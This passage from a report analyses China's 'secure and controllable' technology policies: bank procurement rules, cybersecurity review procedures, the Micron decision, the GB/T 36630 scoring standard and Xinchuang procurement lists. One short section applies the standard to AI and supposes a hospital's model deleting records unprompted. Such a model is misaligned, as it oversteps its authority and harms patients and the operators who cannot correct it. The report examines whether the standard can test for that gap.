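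The suspension applied to Document 317 but not to Document 39, which set the 75 percent target. The CBRC told the Financial Times that agencies were "revising and perfecting the guidelines", according to a statement quoted by Out-Law News.

In August 2015 the regulator resumed work on the rules. Asian Legal Business reported that the regulator's officials had met representatives of Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and other companies and promised fuller consultation on a new version. In SIFMA's *Comments on CBRC Draft Regulations Affecting Technology Purchases* (2015), foreign financial and technology associations again raised the issue of source code, warning that banks' software licences typically forbid them to disclose a supplier's code without permission, so a bank that obeyed a disclosure rule could be sued.

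At trade talks that November, China confirmed that its banks were "free to resume purchasing" technology, in the words of the US trade representative quoted by WTTLonline (2015). Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Trade Issues* (2015) describes this as a commitment to let banks choose which products to buy. The word "resume" suggests that some purchases had stopped. No public replacement for Document 317 seems to have followed, but the policy continued. A 2018 national standard scored products for controllability, and the Xinchuang programme later promoted domestic replacements. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the US government still lists "secure and controllable" technology policies among its concerns.

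### What the banks bought

Banks had begun to buy less from foreign suppliers before Document 317. Schaub reports that the main multinational vendors appeared to have received significantly fewer orders from Chinese financial institutions in 2014. Yao estimated that Chinese brands' share of revenue from business hardware of all kinds, sold to banks and other buyers, rose from 21.3 percent in 2010 to about 43.1 percent in 2014. The rise began well before Snowden's disclosures, so neither the disclosures nor the rules can explain all of it.

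The suspension did not clearly reverse the trend. In their April letter, the trade associations said they understood that banks were still introducing purchasing practices that favoured domestic products. By August, Western executives were describing a recent slump in sales to state-owned banks, and many feared that officials would discourage foreign purchases informally even if the CBRC softened its rules. Yao had seen such pressure in other industries, where customers said that senior managers had told them internally to adopt local brands, without any published regulation.

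An employee in the finance business of the Chinese server maker Inspur nevertheless said in early 2015 that the plan had not yet fundamentally affected the industry. Chinese suppliers were gaining mostly in cheaper equipment, and Yao doubted that banks could quickly give up foreign mainframes even if Beijing wanted them to. None of this evidence extends to 2019, so it cannot show whether banks reached 75 percent.

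## The national security and cybersecurity laws, 2015 to 2026

China's legislature wrote "secure and controllable" into a national statute eleven weeks after the bank regulator suspended Document 317. Later drafters moved away from the phrase. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 promotes "secure and trustworthy" products, and "supply chain security" has been the stated aim of the rules for reviewing sensitive purchases since 2020. The questions officials ask about suppliers have changed much less than the wording.

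### The National Security Law

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed the National Security Law on 1 July 2015. Its Chinese text uses both of the older phrases. Article 24 commits the state to building up "indigenous innovation" and speeding the development of 自主可控 ("indigenous and controllable") strategic technologies. Article 25 commits it to ensuring that core network and information technologies, crucial infrastructure, and the information systems and data of important areas are 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") (DigiChina, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2015).

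The law uses the two phrases much as Document 27 did in 2003. "Indigenous and controllable" describes technology that China is to develop, and "secure and controllable" describes the condition of systems in use, whoever made them. But Document 27 applied "secure and controllable" to techniques for handling imported products, while Article 25 extends it to data. A power company's own records have no foreign manufacturer, so for data the phrase must mean more than Chinese origin, something like protection from access by others.

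The term "core technologies" again concerns foreign suppliers. Lee's examples are computer processors and operating systems, both fields that American companies dominated. Webster (2018), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, notes that Chinese media had named eight American firms, among them Cisco, IBM and Microsoft, as "guardian warriors" deep inside China's networks. Security-minded analysts and officials used "secure and controllable" to describe the alternative to such suppliers. The rest of Article 25 directs the state to punish hacking, theft of secrets and the spread of unlawful content, and does not address machines that depart from their operators' intentions.

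Neither article sets requirements for companies. Article 59, which had practical consequences, required the state to set up national security reviews of, among other things, foreign investments, key technologies and "online information technology products and services".

### "Secure and trustworthy" in the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature published its first draft of the Cybersecurity Law five days later. Under Article 14 of that draft, in DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (First Draft)* (2015), governments were to support network security technology, but the article did not describe the products they should favour. Under the second draft, of July 2016, governments were also to 推广安全可信的网络产品和服务, "promote secure and trustworthy network products and services". The public drafts therefore show no deletion of "secure and controllable", which the drafters chose not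 to carry over from the National Security Law.

The official explanation of the revision, in DigiChina's *The Situation of the Revision of the Cybersecurity Law (Draft)* (2016), attributes the addition to Standing Committee members, local governments, ministries, companies and experts who wanted security and development to advance together, but it does not discuss the choice of term. (The English translation omits the companies, which the Chinese original includes.) English readers could easily have missed the new term, because DigiChina's annotated translation of the second draft renders it as "secure and reliable".

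In the final law, which the legislature passed on 7 November 2016, the phrase appears in Article 16. That article concerns public support for an industry, so a foreign vendor cannot violate it. The obligations that could cost somebody money are in other articles (DigiChina, *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China (Effective June 1, 2017)*, 2018). Suppliers must keep providing security maintenance for the agreed period, which partly addresses the worry about Windows XP. Article 35 requires operators of critical information infrastructure, the networks whose failure could gravely harm the country, to submit purchases that may affect national security to a state review. An operator that uses a product without the required review must stop using it and pay a fine of one to ten times the purchase price.

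The review clause was the most important provision for foreign suppliers, even though it uses none of the disputed adjectives. It had been in the bill since the first draft.

The State Council's regulations on critical information infrastructure, in effect since September 2021, require operators to give priority to "secure and trustworthy" products. This places a duty on buyers, whereas Article 16 had only provided for governments to encourage such products.

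### The regulator's definition

Foreign companies found the new term no more reassuring than the old one. Covington's *China Releases Second Draft of Cybersecurity Law* (2016) noted that the second draft kept many provisions that multinationals feared could be used to discriminate against foreign technology. According to Gowling WLG's *Second draft of China's new cyber security law raises concerns*, many business associations petitioned Premier Li Keqiang for changes. The European Chamber (2016) listed "secure and trustworthy" among the draft's ill-defined terms. It asked the legislature to explain how the phrase differed from "indigenous and controllable", "secure and controllable" and "secure and reliable", three terms already used in Chinese rules.

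Zhao Zeliang of the Cyberspace Administration replied that November by equating three of the four terms. According to USITO, the terms were requirements only for products and services sold into critical information infrastructure that might affect national security.

On 31 May 2017, the day before the law took effect, the Cyberspace Administration gave a fuller explanation in a Q&A on the law. It treated "secure and trustworthy" as equivalent to the two "controllable" phrases and gave all of them the same three-part meaning. First, users should be able to control their own information, as Lawfare's *China’s Cyberspace Administration Attempts to Calm Jittery Businesses* reports. Second, users should control their own systems, so a supplier must not secretly operate a customer's equipment. Third, customers should be free to choose, so a supplier must not exploit their dependence by blocking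 rival products or by ending reasonable support to force an upgrade.

This is the most useful official definition of "controllable" from these years, although it was given in response to a question about "trustworthy". In every part of it, control belongs to the user and the supplier is the threat. The second part is about preventing a maker from taking over an ordinary computer, though it sounds like the system-control reading because it mentions controlling a system. The definition does not depend on nationality, so a Chinese cloud company that harvested its customers' data would fail, while an American one that behaved well could pass.

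Zhao had spoken more openly about the source of the worry in September 2016. In USITO's *Zhao Zeliang's Thoughts on Cybersecurity Review Regime*, he insists that the review targets no country, then cites Snowden as proof that technologically advanced countries can exploit the products they export. Both statements can be true, because a rule that applies to every supplier still falls hardest on those whose governments the reviewer distrusts.

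### Four versions of the review rules

China announced a cybersecurity review regime in May 2014, before either law. Companies providing cloud services to Party and government departments had undergone review by the time the Cybersecurity Law passed, according to USITO's *Zhao Zeliang's Readout of the Cybersecurity Strategy*. The Cyberspace Administration issued trial measures for the reviews in May 2017, a draft replacement in May 2019, final measures in April 2020 and a revision at the end of 2021.

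| Version | Stated aim | "Controllability" among the review criteria | Limit for a "special review" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 trial measures | Raise how "secure and controllable" (安全可控) products and services are | Yes, as a heading for the whole list | No such procedure |
| 2019 draft | Raise how "secure and controllable" (安全可控) critical information infrastructure is | Yes, beside transparency and supply-chain security | 45 working days |
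| 2020 measures | Ensure the "supply chain security" (供应链安全) of that infrastructure | No | 45 working days |
| 2021 revision | The same, plus network and data security | No | 90 working days |

The 2017 measures suggest that the legislature had not retired "controllable" six months earlier. Their first article uses 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"), and the article on criteria requires reviewers to examine products' 安全性、可控性 ("security and controllability"). The English-language China Daily (2017), reporting the Administration's account, left out the contested word and gave the criterion as whether products are "secure and sufficiently managed". This was the version foreign readers were most likely to see.

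Under that heading, the 2017 measures listed the risk that someone illegally controls, disrupts or interrupts a product; risks in its manufacture, delivery and support; the misuse of customers' data; and the exploitation of customers' dependence on the supplier. Law360 (2017) gives cutting off reasonable technical support as an example of such exploitation. "Controllable" therefore already included supply-chain security.

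The 2019 draft appeared about a week after the United States restricted exports to Huawei. It grouped controllability with transparency and supply-chain security, and reviewers would have to consider whether politics, diplomacy or trade could interrupt supply. They would also look beyond the product, at the purchase's effect on the defence industry and on technologies and industries related to critical infrastructure, and at whether a foreign government funded or controlled the supplier.

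In the 2020 text the drafters removed both of those criteria, along with "controllability". They kept political, diplomatic and trade disruption, and listed the harm from supply interruptions separately. Reviewers now also had to consider a product's openness, the diversity of its sources and the reliability of its supply channels. The risk that someone could illegally control the infrastructure was still listed first, so the text continued to use "control" to describe a risk.

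The 2021 revision also requires an internet platform that holds personal information on more than a million users to apply for review before it lists its shares abroad. The change followed the Administration's investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi, which had listed in New York that June. Reviewers must consider whether a foreign government could influence, control or maliciously use the company's data after a listing. Replacing a foreign supplier would not have reduced this risk at Didi, which was a Chinese company running Chinese software.

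### How a purchase goes through review

Suppose an electricity company wants to buy American servers for the system that balances its grid. Its sector regulator has designated the system critical information infrastructure. The measures cover products including high-performance servers, large databases, mass storage, security equipment and cloud services.

The electricity company first judges whether the servers could endanger national security once in use. If they might, the company, not the American vendor, must apply to the Cybersecurity Review Office, part of the Cyberspace Administration. It submits a risk analysis and the procurement documents, including the contract it intends to sign. The contract must oblige the vendor to cooperate with a review. The vendor must also promise not to take data illegally, not to manipulate the customer's equipment, and not to cut off supplies or necessary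 support without good reason. These promises closely follow the three-part definition of 2017.

The Office has 10 working days to decide whether to open a review. A preliminary review takes up to 30 more working days, or 45 in a complicated case. The Office then sends its recommendation to the agencies that share the work, which in 2020 were twelve bodies including the ministries of public security, state security and commerce. They have 15 working days to reply. If they agree, the company gets its answer within 70 working days, or about fourteen weeks.

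If they disagree, the case goes to a special review. The Office consults more widely, analyses the purchase again and seeks approval from the Party's central cyberspace commission, which Xi chairs. Since the 2021 revision, this stage normally lasts up to 90 working days, and the Office can extend it. Even without an extension, the whole process could take 160 working days, not counting time spent supplying extra documents.

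Delay alone may lose a foreign vendor a sale. An electricity company that can buy a Chinese server with little risk of a review has a reason to do so, even if it expects the American one to pass. Webster argued in 2018, when the scope and standards of the reviews were still unclear, that uncertainty about a review adds friction to the market even if nobody manipulates the result. The later measures set deadlines and listed the criteria more clearly, but they did not require the Office to publish its reasoning.

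### Concession or greater precision

Foreign pressure may plausibly explain why "controllable" disappeared. The bank rules had made the phrase "secure and controllable" notorious. According to USITO's *CAC Sheds Light on The Cybersecurity Law*, the Administration maintains that neither the review nor the "secure and trusted" requirement discriminates against foreign products. Drafters who wanted that claim to be believed had good reason to avoid the old phrase.

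The sequence of texts fits this explanation poorly, at least as an account of a change in policy. The legislature used both "controllable" phrases in July 2015, after the protests over the bank rules, and the regulator brought "secure and controllable" back in 2017 and again in the 2019 draft. If "secure and trustworthy" was a concession, the regulator did not keep to it in practice, and its own officials told foreigners that the terms were equivalent. Brookings describes a wider habit of speaking differently to audiences at home and abroad. Xi, for example, warned a domestic audience that "the control of core technology by others is our biggest hidden danger". Using softer wording in the most visible law and harder wording in the implementing rules would fit that habit.

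"Secure and trustworthy" was no more exact. The European Chamber could not tell what it required, and the Administration had to explain "trustworthy" by saying what users should control. Precision is a much better explanation for the 2020 change. "Supply chain security" was already one of the risks under "controllability" in 2017, and the final measures broke the general term into separate risks that a reviewer can assess one at a time. The danger had also become clearer in 2018, when the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. In Webster's view, the ban reinforced Chinese leaders' belief that the United States was a potentially unreliable source of critical technology.

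The drafters probably made some concession in 2020 too, though more in the criteria than in the phrase. They removed a question about foreign government control of the supplier, which would have singled out foreign firms, and one about effects on industry, which would have made protectionism hard to deny. Foreign companies gained something from that, but the drafters kept the criterion most likely to count against an American supplier, the possibility that Washington would order it to stop delivering.

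### Micron

The Cyberspace Administration announced on 31 March 2023 that the Office was reviewing products sold in China by Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. The stated purposes were to protect the supply chain of critical information infrastructure and to prevent hidden product problems from causing cybersecurity risks. On 21 May, the Office announced that Micron had failed the review because its products had 较严重网络安全问题隐患 ("relatively serious hidden cybersecurity problems"), which posed a major risk to that supply chain. It told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products.

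The case differed from the start from the procedure for an electricity company's servers. The announcement mentioned no purchase or application from a buyer. The measures allow the participating agencies to start a review themselves with the central commission's approval, and that is presumably what happened. The agencies were now using a procedure for checking individual contracts to judge a company's whole range of products.

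The Office did not describe the problems, so outsiders can only compare the criteria with what they know about memory chips. A security flaw is possible, because solid-state drives, which Micron also sells, contain a small processor with its own software, and an attacker could exploit a weakness there. But a dangerous flaw would also threaten equipment already installed, and the announcement told operators only to stop buying Micron's products, not to remove the ones they had.

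The risk of a supply interruption fits the order better. In October 2022 the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Chinese officials could reasonably fear that it would next order Micron to restrict its sales. China could also exclude Micron with relatively little disruption, since Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea made comparable memory chips and Chinese manufacturers were improving. However, the measures also require reviewers to value diversity of sources, and excluding Micron left Chinese buyers more dependent on the other two companies that dominated the world market for working memory.

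The US Commerce Department said the restrictions had "no basis in fact", and many observers took them for retaliation. China's foreign ministry said the review had followed the law and targeted no country. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the measures expressly allow reviewers to count political and trade conflict as a security risk. An official sincerely applying that criterion could reach the same result as one seeking retaliation. The Administration did not publish the alleged flaw, which would have helped to distinguish the two. In its 2025 inquiry into Nvidia, it did name the suspected danger, a backdoor.

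The decision also affected companies that it did not bind. Micron told investors in June 2023 that infrastructure operators or government representatives had contacted several of its customers, including phone makers, about their future use of its chips. It estimated that about half of its sales to companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong were at risk, equal to a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. Phone makers had no legal duty to drop Micron, because phones are not critical information infrastructure, but a company that also sells to the state might not want to justify keeping a supplier that had failed the review.

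### The AI article of 2026

The first amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), it raises fines, extends the law's reach abroad and adds a new Article 20 on artificial intelligence. Under the Chinese text, quoted in a report by Jin Xin on the news site Huanqiu, the state is to support basic AI theory and "key technologies such as algorithms" (算法等关键技术) and build up training data and computing power. It is also to improve ethical norms for AI and strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and *anquan* supervision (安全监管), where *anquan* could mean safety, security or both.

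The article, a central provision on AI, does not contain *kekong* ("controllable"), although the drafters could have used "secure, reliable and controllable", the leadership's formula for AI for years. They also kept "secure and trustworthy" as the law's term for the network products that governments should promote. The phrase from the bank rules therefore did not enter AI policy through this statute.

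Both concerns are nonetheless visible in Article 20. Support for algorithms and computing power would reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, although the article does not mention foreign technology. Risk assessment and supervision could cover an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes, but could equally cover leaks, fraud or forbidden content. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) summarises the AI amendments as support for using AI in cybersecurity and for making AI programs more secure. Zhao Peng, a law professor whom Jin quotes, sees an attempt to encourage innovation while helping the technology enter society smoothly.

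Like Article 25 of the National Security Law, the new article is directed at the state and sets no standard that AI developers must meet. If the electricity company bought a foreign AI service to help balance its grid, the Office would rely mainly on the older review rules. It could examine whether the provider might steal data, seize control of the system or withdraw the service. Article 20 provides no method for checking whether the company's engineers could overrule the AI.

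## The 2018 national standard that scores controllability

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote a standard, GB/T 36630, that scores how 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") a product is. The cybersecurity laws and the review rules provide no way to measure this. The standard's five parts cover general principles, processors, operating systems, office suites and general-purpose computers. The authorities issued all five on 17 September 2018, effective 1 April 2019. A standards-library record for *GB/T 36630.5-2018* (2018), the part on computers, lists all five as in force, so the phrase remained in this standard after drafters removed it from the review rules in 2020.

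The introductions to the product parts cite the Cybersecurity Law and the 2017 trial review measures, which used the same phrase for their aim. In practice, however, the standard was only loosely linked to the reviews. *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China*, a 2018 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the review as a "black box" with no published standards that a company could prepare for.

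The "T" in GB/T 36630 means that the standard is only recommended. According to CSIS, TC260 cannot issue compulsory standards, but a recommended one can bind companies in practice once a regulation or a state buyer's tender refers to it. GB/T 36630 has no official pass mark, so each customer can decide what score to demand.

### Three rights of the user

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018), the part of the standard on general principles, bases controllability on three user rights. These closely match the three points in the Cyberspace Administration's May 2017 explanation. The first is the "data control right", which an office suite would violate if it uploaded a ministry's drafts to its maker without telling the ministry.

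The "product control right" bars the supplier from operating the user's product over the network without authorisation. For example, many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets an administrator restart or reconfigure the server remotely. A manufacturer that kept a hidden password for the controller could control the server from abroad.

The "product selection right" protects customers who depend on a supplier from being locked in or cut off. Part 1 expressly forbids "maliciously" interrupting supply.

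As in 2017, the definition is based on the user's power over the supplier's product, not on the supplier's nationality. Part 1 also requires non-discriminatory indicators and the same scoring rules for similar products. But the formal definition ends its list of rights with 等 ("and so on"), which leaves room for other rights.

The definition mostly covers misconduct. A chipmaker that stops deliveries because its government orders it to has not interrupted supply "maliciously", and may have tried hard to avoid stopping. The scoring still counts the risk of such a stoppage, because evaluators also judge whether a supplier is able to keep supplying.

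### How the scoring works

An evaluation starts with an application from the user. The evaluator then asks the supplier for samples, documents and other evidence, draws up a plan, carries out on-site checks and analyses the results. Some products have a "priority" item, which the evaluator checks first. If a product fails it, the product scores zero and the evaluation ends. All other items are "general".

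The parts on operating systems and office suites, State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 36630.3-2018* (2018) and *GB/T 36630.4-2018* (2018), set no priority item and use the same eight indicators:

- **Research and production:** transparency of the design, reproducibility of the product, ability to develop its key technologies, and adaptability to a secure "ecosystem", which presumably means working with the other products that buyers use.
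- **Supply chain:** ability to keep supplying the product, and the reliability of the supplier's own supply chain.
- **Service:** ability to support the product, and proper handling of the user's data.

Processors follow the same framework but have a priority item. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 36630.2-2018* (2018) requires the supplier to "legally own or use" the intellectual property in its chip. In Part 1's example, a processor scores zero if a court has found that it infringes someone's rights and the supplier has not properly resolved the matter. A licence from an American company is enough to meet this condition, so it is much weaker than the one in Article 21 of the 2007 rules, which required Chinese intellectual property in a product's core technology.

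The companies that helped draft the processor part had an interest in that wording. They included Loongson, which designs its own chips, but also Hygon and Zhaoxin, which built theirs on licensed foreign designs. Under a strict origin rule, these two Chinese companies could have scored zero.

CSIS describes some of the more demanding criteria. To show reproducibility, a supplier must "completely reproduce the full process of product design" and explain all the critical technology. For continuity of supply, evaluators ask whether the product and its core team are free from the influence of "economic and political factors". Evaluators also score the company's market credibility and reputation, which CSIS found had no clear definition, and a small item covers compliance with Chinese encryption rules.

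The standard's processor part treats controllability as one attribute among several and leaves security functions and performance to other standards. The score therefore does not measure how secure a chip is in the ordinary sense, and a processor could score well even if an accidental flaw let any competent intruder read passwords.

### A licensed processor and a domestic one

Suppose two Chinese companies each offer a bank a server processor. One resembles Hygon, whose chips began with a design licensed from the American company AMD. The other resembles Loongson, whose 3C6000 processor uses the company's own instruction set, the basic commands a chip can carry out. Hu Weiwu, Loongson's chief designer, told China Central Television (2025) that the chip has no overseas technology licence and relies on no overseas supply chain.

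The table illustrates how the framework would apply to both companies and to a foreign manufacturer such as Intel. It does not record real evaluations.

| Item | Chinese company with a licensed design | Chinese company with its own design | Foreign manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to the intellectual property | Passes while its licence is valid | Passes | Passes |
| Transparent design | Can show what the licence allows | Can show everything it designed | Can show everything, if willing |
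| Reproducible design | Depends on how much it received and learned | Strong | Strong, if it reveals enough |
| Continued supply | The licensor's government may intervene | Strong, if its factories can keep producing | Its own government may intervene |
| Reliable supply chain | Weak if core parts come from abroad | Strong if core parts are domestic | Traceable, but exposed to politics |
| Service and data handling | Can provide local staff and records | Can provide local staff and records | Can provide both through a Chinese office |

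The licensee passes the priority item as easily as its rival but could lose points on reproducibility. If AMD's engineers designed the core, the licensee's own engineers may be unable to explain why a circuit works as it does. They could learn this by studying and reworking the design for some years. Intel would probably outscore the licensee on this item at first, since it designed its own chips.

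The licensee has less influence over continued supply. In June 2019, less than three months after the standard took effect, the United States added Hygon to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology. This was the kind of political risk for which an evaluator could have marked Hygon down that April. Hygon could continue to develop the design it already had but could not count on AMD for a newer one.

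A domestically designed chip can also depend on foreign suppliers. Huawei designed its Kunpeng 920 server processor in China, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured it, and US export rules ended that arrangement in 2020. If Hu's account of Loongson's supply chain is right, Loongson does not depend on a foreign manufacturer in this way. Chinese chip factories still use foreign equipment, though, so the score would depend on how far back an evaluator traced the supply chain.

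### What disclosure can achieve

A foreign manufacturer can meet most of the indicators by documenting its design, letting inspectors examine code, recording where components come from and showing how its support staff handle customers' data. Each disclosure burdens the manufacturer, and foreign companies objected to the most burdensome one when TC260 published drafts in 2016.

The drafts for processors, operating systems and office suites called for source code. *Tech Giants Push Back Against China's New Cyber Security Bill* (Parmar, 2016) quotes Microsoft's objection that sharing code "only proves there is source code". Microsoft preferred to let officials look at code in its "transparency center" in Beijing. The objection was reasonable, since code filed under the bank rules had the same limits as evidence. But withholding the code does not make a backdoor easier to find, and Microsoft's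 offer to show it to officials implied that inspection has some value.

TC260 rejected Microsoft's comment. In the European Chamber's *Submission of Comments to TC260 on Secure & Controllable Standards* (2016), European companies also asked it to drop the requirements to provide source code and keep data in China. They asked whether the "recommended" standards would in effect become compulsory for state-owned companies and critical infrastructure. Industry sources later told CSIS that the final versions no longer required source code. CSIS thought companies might still face pressure to disclose it, since evaluators could ask for code as "verification" before awarding a high score.

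Disclosure cannot remove the risk that politics will disrupt supply, a problem Oracle would also have faced under the bank rules. Intel asked TC260 to clarify the item on political disruption, and the committee marked the comment "partially accepted", according to Data Center Dynamics, but CSIS still found political factors among the criteria in 2018. A foreign company could reduce the risk by holding large stocks in China or licensing a local manufacturer. Only a supplier whose design, staff and production were beyond the reach of foreign governments could eliminate it. In practice that supplier would have to be Chinese, and many Chinese companies would fail too.

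CSIS is harsher, calling "secure and controllable" a code word for favouring local companies and saying it rests on the "inaccurate assumption that geography matters for security". That criticism is largely fair for backdoors and ordinary flaws. It is much less convincing for supply, because a supplier's location determines which government can order it to stop selling, as the export restrictions on Hygon and Huawei showed.

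TC260's public log of comments on the drafts contains direct evidence that some officials wanted more than the published criteria required. In it, Guo Qiquan, chief engineer of the police ministry's network security bureau, described the general trend as a shift to domestic production. "But it can't be written that way, so one calls it independent and controllable," he wrote, and the committee marked the suggestion as approved. Guo was apparently referring to 自主可控 ("indigenous and controllable"), not to the phrase in the standard's title. The remark shows what one senior official hoped the drafting would achieve, but the final processor standard still accepts a foreign licence.

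### A test of origin

The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state testing body that also helped draft GB/T 36630, runs a separate evaluation for "indigenous and original" (自主原创) products. The center checks who created the technology, and the evaluation's stated aims include supporting innovative companies and making products more secure and controllable in fields that affect national security.

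The developer first declares that the product is its own work. According to the Evaluation Center's white paper (2017), testers then examine all the source code behind the key technologies for "homology", meaning signs that it shares an origin with other code. They visit the company to judge whether it could have developed the product itself, and they consider the "nature of the enterprise", though the white paper does not specify which kinds of enterprise pass. The process normally takes about 50 working days, and a panel of experts reviews the result. A successful product receives a certificate valid for three years.

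Both evaluations can involve examining source code, but for different purposes. An inspector protecting the user's control checks what the code does, such as whether it sends files to an outside address, while homology analysis traces where the code came from. If a Chinese company copied a well-understood foreign program and removed every suspicious function, the result might be quite safe to use but would fail on originality. Code the company wrote itself would be original even if it contained a backdoor.

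Disclosure does little to help foreign companies pass an origin test, because full disclosure would only confirm that the product is foreign. The "safe and reliable" test behind China's later approved-product lists also requires disclosure. Fortune (2024) reports that a foreign chip company would have to submit complete research documentation and code.

*Guidance for Software Autonomous and Controllable Ability Test Based on Cyber Range* (2024), a draft software standard from a Chinese industry alliance, reprints the definition of "secure and controllable" from GB/T 36630 and separately defines "indigenous and controllable". The second definition requires a product to meet "secure and controllable" standards and also not to depend on foreign countries or companies for its core technology, materials, parts or production processes. A product that meets the first definition can therefore fail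 the second because of where its technology or parts come from.

The draft gives software one to five points each for mastery of the technology, continuity of delivery and security, then multiplies the three scores. Mastery depends on the share of components that the developer wrote or took from Chinese open-source projects. A program with a 60 percent share gets two points for mastery, so even with full marks for continuity and security it scores 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 out of 125, or "medium-low". With a 95 percent share, the same program would score 125. Chinese origin does not compensate for poor security, since a fully Chinese program with serious unfixed vulnerabilities could score only 5 × 5 × 1 = 25.

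### Applying the definition to an AI model

An AI model would count as an information technology product under Part 1, which covers any hardware, software, system or service that processes data. TC260 did not write a part for AI models, but the three rights fit a model that a customer uses over the internet. If a Chinese hospital relied on an American chatbot, the provider could keep patients' records, change the model overnight or withdraw it. OpenAI blocked access from China to its programming interface in July 2024.

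The hospital could avoid most of these dangers by downloading a model and running it on its own servers. The model might still recommend a fatal dose or, if it could act on the hospital's systems, delete records without being told to. Neither would violate the three rights as Part 1 explains them, because the supplier has taken nothing and given no commands. The standard contains no test of whether people can predict, correct or stop a model, though its general statement that users should control their products could be stretched to cover a disobedient one.

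The standard's indicators could give false reassurance. A company that kept a model's training data, code and settings might be able to repeat the training and score highly on reproducibility. Its engineers could still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer or predict what it would do in a new situation.

The AI industry was already using phrases from procurement by then. In May 2018, Robin Li, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, called "security and controllability" the highest principle of AI research and development. CSIS treats this as marketing that borrowed the procurement term. That is possible, but Li's sentence does not mention suppliers, and a principle for AI research could as easily concern how AI systems behave.

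GB/T 36630 also assumes that more user control is better, which is often false for a powerful AI model. If a customer were using such a model to design a nerve agent, a supplier that shut the model down remotely would infringe the customer's product control right, unless the customer had authorised such intervention.

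## Government procurement lists for domestic computers, software and AI chips

Xinchuang (信创) is the Chinese state's programme to move government offices and state-owned companies onto domestic computers and software. The name is short for "information technology application innovation" and does not refer to security or control. The 2018 standard let each customer decide what score a product needed. For Xinchuang, state testers and ministries draw up lists of approved products, so a purchasing officer mainly has to check whether a computer's processor and operating system are listed.

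### From government offices to state-owned companies

In December 2013, six months after Snowden's first disclosures, Xi Jinping wrote a comment on a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He wrote that China had to end its dependence on others for some key technologies and equipment soon, and that officials should draw up a strategy with a clear timetable. An annual industry survey, 网信自主创新调研报告编委会's *2021 网信自主创新调研报告* (2022), reproduces the comment and credits it with guiding the growth of Xinchuang. Many of the survey's contributors sell Chinese processors, operating systems or security software, so they had reason to describe progress generously, though they also admit many failings.

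The programme started in Party and government offices, with products that were barely usable. *China Intensifies Push to ‘Delete America’ From Its Technology* (Lin, 2024) cites a local official who said that in 2016, opening and closing a spreadsheet could take all day on a machine with KylinOS, an operating system from a company with military links. The official compared the latest version to Windows 7, which Microsoft released in 2009.

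In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that the Party leadership's central office had ordered public institutions to remove foreign computers and software within three years. The order was not public, but tenders from those years show the change. In 2018 the customs office in Ningbo sought rack servers and stated a preference for brands such as Dell and for Intel processors. Five years later it asked for servers with Huawei chips from Chinese companies.

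By early 2022 Xinchuang was spreading from government offices to other sectors, according to the industry survey. Chinese analysts usually count eight such sectors: finance, telecoms, electricity, oil, transport, aerospace, education and health care. State-owned companies dominate several of them, and the government can give those companies instructions that it could not easily give private firms.

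### The two versions of Document 79

Lin reports that in September 2022 SASAC, the agency that supervises state-owned companies, issued an order known as Document 79. It requires those in finance, energy and other sectors to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027. The companies must report quarterly on their progress in replacing software for email, human resources and business management. Lin's sources said the order was so sensitive that senior officials and executives could read it but not make copies.

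SASAC has published a document with the same number and year, but on another subject. SASAC's *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class Enterprises* (2022) tells state-owned companies to raise their quality and efficiency by comparing themselves with the world's best. CSET, which translated the notice, points out that it stresses in-house innovation but does not mention removing foreign software. The published notice may have a confidential part, or two documents may share the number. In either case, the public text is not evidence of the 2027 deadline.

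The evidence for the deadline comes from people who spoke to journalists. In March 2024, two people briefed on the matter told the Financial Times, in a story reprinted by the NZ Herald, that SASAC had ordered state companies to finish switching to domestic suppliers by 2027 and that the quarterly reports had begun in 2023. Their account matches Lin's on the agency, the deadline and the reporting, which makes the order credible. The accounts differ on how thorough the replacement must be, because the Financial Times's sources said that some foreign technology could stay. Lin also found that some state companies were delaying replacing products essential to their core business because they doubted that the Chinese alternatives were stable enough.

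### How a product gets onto the public list

The test results that government buyers use are public. On 26 December 2023 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which also ran the "indigenous and original" test, issued its first list of "secure and reliable" (安全可靠) products. The Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES reported that the list covered processors, operating systems and centralised databases.

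A manufacturer applies for assessment voluntarily, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted CNITSEC Safety and Reliability Assessment Work Guide for IT Products (Trial)*. After receiving its research documents and code, evaluators examine the product's whole life, from research to after-sales maintenance, and judge its core technology, security and "sustainable development". The Financial Times found in a notice from the testing agency that the top criterion is how much of the design, development and production takes place in China. A product that passes receives a grade and stays on the list for three years.

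In this evaluation, "reliable" means that the manufacturer can keep developing, delivering and supporting the product, as well as that the product rarely breaks down. Industry standards from 2024 use the word in the same broad way. *9项电子行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表*, an official summary, lists a "secure and reliable" standard for server operating systems that covers delivery and service in addition to technical reliability. So although the evaluators dropped "controllable" from the name, they still test for much of what it meant in procurement. The industry abbreviates the evaluation to *anke* (安可), which could also be short for "secure and controllable".

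"Reliable" is also the middle word in the leadership's formula for AI. Someone reading a speech on AI will probably take it to mean that a model seldom makes mistakes, but a procurement official could also take it to mean that the supplier is dependable.

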